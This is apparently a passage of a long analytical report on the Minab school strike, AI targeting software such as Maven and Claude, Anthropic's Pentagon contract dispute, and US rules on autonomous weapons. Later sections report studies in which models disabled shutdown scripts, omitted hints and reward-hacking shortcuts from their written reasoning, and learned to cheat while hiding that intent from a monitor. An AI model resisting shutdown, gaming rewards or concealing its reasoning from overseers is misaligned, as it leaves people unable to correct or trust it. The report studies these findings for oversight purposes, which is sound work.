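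Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven, but accounts of its role differ. Futurism, quoting the New York Times, says it worked with Maven to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Suggesting targets is a much more serious use of a language model, because a target is a proposal to attack, while a point of interest is something for an analyst to look at. The figure of 1,000 may not be good evidence that Claude suggested targets, since American and Israeli forces also struck roughly 1,000 targets that day and someone may have confused the two numbers.

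Days before the war, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly over their contract terms. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If he is right, an investigator can no longer learn what Claude did in February by watching Maven work, and would have to rely on whatever records the Pentagon and its contractors kept.

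### Whether AI had a part in the error

Officials told the New York Times that the mistake was ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame the analysts who build target lists ahead of a war, and it describes the error as one that AI would be unlikely to make. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a good precedent for this view, since it involved no AI and reportedly happened because planners used an outdated map.

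Others think the software may have made an old mistake more dangerous. Just Security argues that if Maven took in the DIA's labels without checking them, it did not create the error but "may have laundered it into the strike package", because an old label in a modern system would have looked like fresh analysis. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can produce those errors faster. O'Connor also mentions reports that blame over-reliance on AI.

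Nearly everyone agrees that the false label existed before Maven was used in this war, but they disagree about Maven's part in the strike. Maven might only have displayed the label to officers who would have used it anyway. It might have ranked the site highly enough to put it on the first day's list. Or its speed might have led commanders to expect a long list quickly, which made them impatient with warnings. The software's share of the blame would differ in each case, and no public record shows which one happened.

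A Guard naval base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz was an obvious target for the first day, so planners would probably have attacked the compound without any AI. The better criticism of the software is that nobody had set it up to catch the mistake. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag a "naval building" that the public map shows as a school. Semafor's claim that AI would have avoided the error holds only for a system with such a check, because a system that treats the DIA's label as fact will repeat it.

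Lewis says militaries don't get tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Lawfare argues that the central problem is the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it. That seems right about the cause of this strike, but the process now runs partly on software, so anyone who wants to fix it will need to know what the software does.

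### A thousand targets in a day

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is the pace Kurilla described, one target every 86 seconds. If n teams review targets at the same time, around the clock, each target gets

n × 86.4 seconds

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of what a lawyer on each team could do in that time.

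| Teams at work at any moment | Time per target | What a lawyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | The label, the location and the estimate of civilian harm |
| 10 | 14 minutes | Also the latest image and its date, and the no-strike list |
| 50 | 72 minutes | Also public maps, a web search and a call to the analyst who last confirmed the target |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | Also images from several earlier years, side by side |

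One team could do little more than read the file. Ten teams might well have spotted the school, because the date on the image would have been a warning and the playground was visible. A more careful check of 45 minutes per target would take 750 hours for 1,000 targets. Doing that in a day would require 32 teams on duty at all times, or 64 teams in total working twelve-hour shifts. At three people per team, that is 192 people, which a country able to strike 1,000 targets in a day can staff.

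The calculation makes the first day look more rushed than it was, because it counts only the hours in that day, and Central Command reviewed targets before the operation began. Ten teams working eight hours a day for a month could have given each of 1,000 targets the same 2 hours 24 minutes as a hundred teams working for 24 hours on the day itself. The school was in the same place throughout that period, so a lack of time on February 28 doesn't explain why nobody caught the error.

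Staff have less time for each target once a war is under way and they have to find new ones. The total number of targets had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, or about 400 a day after the first day. A single team working around the clock would have three and a half minutes for each. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to confirm that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

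More time or more lawyers would not have helped if the reviewers only reread the same file. Military lawyers take part at every level of American targeting, but a legal review that started from the DIA's label would have missed the error, according to Just Security. A clerk searching the web would have been more useful, because the clerk would have checked a different source.

### Applying the duty of precautions

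Just Security concludes that failing to keep the intelligence current breached the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, a breach separate from the question of distinction. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached the same conclusion in March.

If the reports are accurate, checking the target was plainly feasible. It was a fixed building, the attacker chose the day of the attack, and ordinary satellite images showed what the building was. An American analyst had done the necessary work years earlier. These facts weaken the Pentagon's best defence, which is that feasibility depends on time and resources, and no staff can re-examine every building in a country. The United States also reads the law as protecting an attacker who reasonably believed, in good faith, that the target was lawful, but it is hard to call the belief reasonable if, as reported, nobody had tested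 it.

The false label also distorted the proportionality assessment. Planners who thought the building was part of a base would have expected few civilians inside it, and would have left the pupils out of their estimates for strikes on the buildings next door. Even if every missile had landed on the real base, planners should have weighed the harm that bombing it could do to the full school beside it. Starting the attack later might have spared the children with very little military disadvantage, but planners could have chosen to wait for that reason only if they knew the children were there.

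Investigators also need to find out whether anyone reassessed the attack after the first missile. If the operators sent all three on a fixed schedule, nobody may have been able to stop the second and third. The duty to cancel an attack would then have been of little use after launch, as with the munition out of radio contact.

A war crimes conviction is still unlikely. Just Security notes that the crime requires intent, and that nobody in the chain appears to have known the building was a school. It says a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic, since that requires only negligence. It also says superiors would probably not be liable unless they had received specific warnings about the misclassification. The warnings that CNN's sources described concerned old intelligence in general, not this building. They strengthen a dereliction case, but would probably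 not be enough for a war crimes case against a commander.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Reports about Israel's Lavender system describe much shorter reviews. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* who had worked with the system in Gaza. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. A check of a sample had reportedly found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

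At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The consistent accounts of six officers are substantial evidence, but the officers are anonymous, and the military has not released records that would let anyone check either version.

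People created the false label at Minab, and software may have passed it on. In the officers' account of Gaza, people passed on a label that software had created. In both cases, the reviewers seem to have confirmed what was in the file without looking for evidence that it was wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, reports a well-known early experiment on it. Students did a simulated flying task in which they responded to events on their instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time,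 although they had been told that the other instruments were fully reliable.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision much closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in about 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

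Because the advice was random, deferring to it could only do harm. But the brigade commander's system was right 98% of the time, so deferring to it would usually have improved her decisions. The experiment is more worrying for cases like Minab, in which a normally reliable source is wrong about one building. People who change their minds because of a robot's random advice will probably also defer to a trusted system when it is wrong. However, the participants were ordinary volunteers who had seen each image for only a moment, and trained officers with a file to study might do better.

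Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore put officers in the group most likely to over-rely on the system.

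In three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human expert. This fits Minab well, since the officers there reportedly deferred to a database entry that people had written, and removing the AI from a headquarters would not stop officers from deferring to such entries.

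### What outsiders could find out about the software

In March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which was meant to make it more independent, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. On May 19 the head of Central Command said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June senators drafted a bill to block much of Hegseth's travel budget until Congress received the unredacted findings, according to WOKV, a Florida radio station. In October senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November 3 elections, according to Sing Tao Daily's *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026). O'Connor found that the findings were still unpublished on November 26.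 By comparison, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Families of the dead have turned to an Iranian court. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) reported the first civil hearing in Tehran at the end of November. The court can hear witnesses, but it has no practical way to obtain records from Central Command.

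Outsiders have still identified the type of missile, traced the building's history year by year and named 157 of the dead, almost entirely from public images and interviews. The same methods can't show what was on an officer's screen. An investigator would need the version of Maven in use and the records it drew on. They would also need to know whether Maven displayed the age of the DIA's label, what Claude produced about the site, if anything, and who approved the target and how long that took.

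Nothing in the reports suggests that Maven was superhuman. An analyst with an internet connection could have corrected the building's label without following any difficult reasoning. Human review still failed, and nine months later the public can't tell whether the software did more than repeat that label. The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit its report within 30 days of completing it. That report could explain the database error in full and still leave out the software's logs.

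## Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the model for everything the law allows. The dispute that followed tests limits set by a supplier, whose contract can forbid uses that the law of war permits.

### From a usage policy to a blacklist

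Most of the documents became public because Anthropic sued. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the Pentagon has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for military customers to permit offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

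That autumn the Pentagon demanded new terms letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because designation is for suppliers that endanger national security and the Act is for suppliers the government can't do without.

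Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. In the memo, Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. On March 4, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

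### Two statutes and two results

The government excluded Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviews exclusions under each. Anthropic challenged both exclusions on March 9. It has won one case and, so far, lost the other.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
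| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Interim ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
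| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Any error was harmless |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the statute requires, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work. She held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms doesn't fit the definition. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

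She did not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful, whether Claude could safely operate one, or whether a supplier may enforce limits on how a customer uses its model. She also did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought this was enough to meet the definition. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage" and so means deliberate deception. Otherwise, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same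 label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a narrower threat.

The courts' accounts of the motive conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a defence contractor couldn't use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin's evidence of retaliation is strongest for those wider measures.

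On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the court would grant the petition, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, Anthropic still had the San Francisco ruling in its favour, but the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force, and appeals could take years.

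### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is about democracy. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not a technology company. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. A supplier's limits may also change with its management, possibly during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

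For example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander with two hours to act could work that way. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, and Amodei accepted in a public statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. By that account, the two sides were arguing over who had the authority to decide, since neither wanted those uses.

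The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier whose terms it likes, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic for its terms, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another product.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government in May, also said the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. This is a real technical problem, because even 30,000 trials without a refusal might miss one that someone had trained into a model for rare circumstances. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model. It also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so getting the company to agree to "all lawful uses" would not have removed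 the danger.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic objected mainly that legislators had not written existing law with AI in mind. An agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and a model could assemble them into an account of that person's life. ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic with a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

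The claim about reliability has held up well, because Anthropic's models have mistaken real companies' computers for part of an exercise. But this argument will weaken as models improve. If a system were shown to judge targets better than any officer, Anthropic would have to lift the exclusion or defend it on other grounds. It hinted at a moral objection when it told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Such an objection could survive any improvement in the technology, but it is much more vulnerable to the Pentagon's question about who elected the company.

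### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. By then Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and later published some of the wording.

OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A later amendment bars their intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own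 safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances.

Amodei told employees that this safety layer was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the government put into the court record. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI. But the published wording supports a narrower criticism. The clause on weapons forbids only what other rules already forbid, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires human judgment but not human control. It is hard to name a weapon that the directive would allow and the clause would exclude. Fixing the rules as of the signing date is a more substantial protection, because it would still matter if a later government abandoned the directive.

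One supplier's refusal can't keep a capability from an army that has other suppliers. At most, the army has to spend time and money switching. Trump's order allowed six months for the switch, and the Pentagon had reportedly finished by October. A limit shared by suppliers would be more effective, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, each company has a reason to avoid being the first to propose one.

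### What a supplier can see

Anthropic could not have enforced its exclusions even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Once it hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't read the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. Claude Gov includes software that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. The policy bound the Pentagon, but Anthropic had no way to verify compliance.

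An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or the model's competence. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's memo still listed the episode among the reasons for treating the company as a threat, and the appeals court included it in its account of the Pentagon's case. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models.

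Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, calls this kind of arrangement a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Most outsiders already can't see inside national security agencies, and the agencies now use software whose reasoning their own staff can't see. Despite the secrecy, a cleared inspector or a member of an intelligence committee can read the file and ask an official why the agency chose a target. But if the official relied on an opaque model, even an inspector with complete access may learn only that the model recommended the target.

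Deeks has argued elsewhere that technology companies can act as a partial check on secret agencies, because they know things the public doesn't. But a supplier may know little about how its model is used. Anthropic's researchers understand how they trained Claude but not what officers ask it to do. The Pentagon has the prompts and outputs but knows much less about the training, so an investigator looking into a strike would need information from both. OpenAI's cleared staff could see more under its arrangement, since they work with models running in the cloud, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public what they saw.

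A supplier can also train a model to refuse a task, and that limit still works inside a classified network the company can't see into. But the model has to recognise the task. If a program uses it only to label vehicles in photographs, it can't tell whether the labels go to an analyst or straight to a drone. The D.C. Circuit majority also created a legal difficulty by treating training that shapes what Claude will do as a form of manipulation. Under that reasoning, building in a refusal gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude that supplier, even if the supplier announces the refusal.

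### What "lawful use" rules out

The law of war binds the Pentagon regardless of its contracts. A promise to use a model only lawfully could still let the supplier end the contract after a breach, but only if the supplier found out about it. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in advice that outsiders never see. The table compares how the two standards would probably apply.

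| Use of the model | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic's exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a deliberate attack on a hospital that is treating patients and has no military use | Forbidden | Forbidden only by the underlying law, unless the attack is autonomous |
| Proposing an oil terminal as a target because of its revenue | Allowed on the American reading of the law | Allowed if a person decides |
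| Judging whether expected civilian deaths are excessive, with an officer approving the strike | Allowed if Pentagon lawyers think a machine may do the analysis | Allowed |
| Choosing and attacking targets with no further human action | Allowed if Pentagon lawyers approve the weapon | Forbidden |

"Lawful use" is a clear limit in the hospital case, because nearly every lawyer would agree on the answer. For the other uses, governments or scholars disagree about what the law requires, so the party the phrase is supposed to limit gets to decide what is lawful. Opaque systems make this worse. If nobody can tell whether a system's recommendation rests on good evidence, lawyers can't easily show that relying on it was unreasonable, and the use stays "lawful" by default.

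Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous warfare is more definite because it depends on what the machine does, not on a disputed legal opinion. Applying it would still require a definition of autonomy, and the drone swarm hunting a scattered tank formation shows how hard that is to write. The exclusion also barely restricts decision support. Claude could help rank targets inside Maven without breaching the policy, so the exclusion would not have prevented the Minab strike. It would also allow an officer to approve a target every 86 seconds, or a staff to accept every recommendation from a superhuman planner as long as someone signed each one.

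## United States rules on human judgment, shut-off and records

OpenAI's contract bars its models from autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the clause is only as strict as those rules. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In 2026 senators tried to write parts of it into law and to add requirements for shut-off controls and records.

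### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who reads the test results and then sends a drone swarm into a ten-kilometre square for two hours may satisfy the rule without seeing any of the targets.

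A stricter rule, such as requiring a person to approve every shot, would ban the guns that protect ships from missiles. But the flexible wording could fail badly with a superhuman system. If the machine judges targets better than any officer, the Pentagon could argue that the appropriate level of human judgment is close to none.

In practice, the directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They need evidence from realistic tests that it works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. This last requirement suits a superhuman weapon well because it limits the weapon without requiring anyone to follow its reasoning.

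Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. Decision-support software like Maven generally falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, though Congress has required it to report changes since December 2023. Later defence acts require it to report waivers of the review as well. When senators proposed putting the directive into law in the summer of 2026, they still used the 2023 version.

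The 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) by April 1, 2026. The committee must study how such systems might develop, including in rival countries, and propose a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing them. Its report is due on January 31, 2027. The act doesn't restrict what the military may do with a superhuman system.

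### What the Senate committee proposed

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy and authorises its spending. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow supervision, include means of intervention and termination, have fail-safes for manual control, give controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. In the same draft, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

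A vote to take up the bill in the full Senate failed on July 14, when the 50–46 result fell ten short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on its own draft and the bill the House had passed. Its announcement does not mention the AI rules, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day. The June requirements are therefore good evidence of what the committee wanted, but not of what Congress agreed to.

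The title on research in the House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains sections on the Pentagon's test office and on a faster testing route for some programmes. It also includes a "test and evaluation repository", which an earlier print from the House Armed Services Committee describes as a register of places where the military can test equipment. That would make it different from the repository of AI incidents that the Senate committee proposed.

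Part of the June text came from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4. The bill's qualifiers could weaken its requirements. Designers must meet them only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the provisions on supervision, termination and fail-safes apply "when appropriate given system design". A contractor that designed a munition to fly without a radio link could say that a stop control was not appropriate to the design.

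Definitions matter as much. Kelly's bill limits "use of force" to kinetic force, so using software to shut down a town's water pumps over a computer network would not count as force, even if people fell ill. The bill covers weapons that "select and engage" targets unaided, while a competing bill in Congress covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Under the competing bill, a weapon that identified targets by itself would count as autonomous even if a person chose the target and fired.

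### Noticing in time to press stop

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew supervised the system and could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide, and nothing on their screens clearly contradicted the label. Because nobody realised the error in time, they fired and killed both airmen.

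Speed makes this worse. A command that attacks 1,000 targets a day strikes about 42 an hour. If a faulty update makes 5% of its strikes unlawful and the staff take six hours to notice, the command will already have carried out about 12 unlawful strikes. Supervisors also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth showed that people monitoring a dial for occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour.

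An operator can't easily tell whether a superhuman system's surprising decision is a fault or an insight. When the brigade commander disagreed with her system, she was usually wrong, so stopping it at every surprise would mostly block correct decisions. But in a town, where few buildings are lawful targets, her doubts about a strike were usually right, so she should stop the system there first and investigate afterwards. If she waits until she can prove the system wrong, she will almost never stop it.

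The software might also interfere with the shut-off control. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems and warned that a script would shut them down partway through. Several disabled the script, in some set-ups up to 97% of the time, and some did so even when told not to interfere. Google DeepMind researchers later found that the behaviour disappeared in the models they tried when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over finishing the task. That suggests confusion about the task more than a wish to survive. A weapon's designers should still put the shut-off switch where the planning software can't alter it.

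Permission that expires would limit the harm from an unnoticed fault better than a shut-off button would. If the command's system had to stop after 30 minutes unless an officer renewed its authority, such a fault could cause at most about 21 strikes before a person had to act. This limit would hold even if the planner were far cleverer than the officer. It would fail if the officer renewed out of habit, so each renewal ought to require a fresh check, such as viewing the last five targets through an independent camera.

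### Manual control of something too complex to control

The fail-safe in Kelly's bill would enable manual control when an enemy jams or deceives an autonomous system, but jamming usually cuts the radio link that manual control depends on. A drone that has lost its link can hold fire, fly home or land, and any of these is a better fail-safe than waiting for a pilot who can't reach it. Holding fire can be dangerous, though, because a ship's crew may die if its defensive gun switches itself off during a missile attack.

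Taking over also requires people who can do the job. If an AI planner is coordinating 500 drones, a staff with 20 trained pilots can take control of 4% of them. The bill sensibly requires operators to keep passing tests in manual target identification so that they don't lose the skill. But practice wouldn't let them continue a campaign plan they couldn't understand. To take over from a superhuman planner, the staff would need to have a simpler plan of their own ready and accept that it might be much worse.

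The conflict is clearest in the monitoring requirement, under which operators must receive enough information about a system's status and "decision logic" to understand and oversee it. Nobody can fully follow a superhuman system's reasons, so a strict reading would ban every such system, including any that would spare civilians. A loose reading, relying on the words "to the maximum extent practicable", would accept whatever explanation the system produced. The bill doesn't settle which reading applies, and the Pentagon's lawyers would have good reason to choose the loose one.

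### What a log could have shown after Minab

Records of target-selection data are the most useful part of the proposal. After the Minab strike, such a record could have shown what Maven and Claude each contributed. It would be just as useful for a superhuman system, because an investigator can check that an image was seven years old without understanding how the system interpreted it. Kelly's bill applies its record-keeping rule to any "artificial intelligence capability", which would cover software like Maven, but its certification rule covers only weapons that can attack without human supervision.

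Records of "logic" are harder to use. For a simple program like Arkin's governor, the log can list each rule and whether it was true. A language model performs billions of numerical operations, and a printout of them would explain nothing. The obvious substitute is its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Because it reads like an officer's notes, an investigator will be tempted to treat it the same way.

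### Experiments on stated reasons

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint added, such as an answer hidden in the formatting data. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the amount of detail in a log is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

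Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where a shortcut earned a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Suppose a targeting model has learned to find command posts by counting parked vans. If it reported its real cues as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported the hints, an investigator who read 100 logs of strikes that depended on the vans would find the vans mentioned in about 25. The rest might list radio traffic and the shape of the roof instead. Those reasons could all be true and satisfy a lawyer, even if they played no part in the model's choice of target.

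Written reasoning is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the task is harder. METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the clue. A model can more easily leave out a hint it can use without writing anything down than a calculation it needs to write out. Touchent's nuclear board game provides similar evidence. Changing only the language in which Claude reasoned changed how often it recommended a launch, so the written steps, or at least their language, evidently affected the decision.

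Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down. An army could easily repeat this mistake. If its developers trained a targeting model until the logs contained nothing a lawyer would object to, the model might still choose the same strikes.

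These experiments used models well over a year old, and newer models need to write out less of their reasoning. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, without writing any steps, could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person three and a half minutes. He found that the length of problem models could solve this way had been doubling about every nine months. If the trend has held, it is now close to nine minutes. Targeting is a different task from mathematics, but when a command allows 86 seconds per target, each judgment is short enough for a model to make without written reasoning.

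### Rerunning the decision and looking inside

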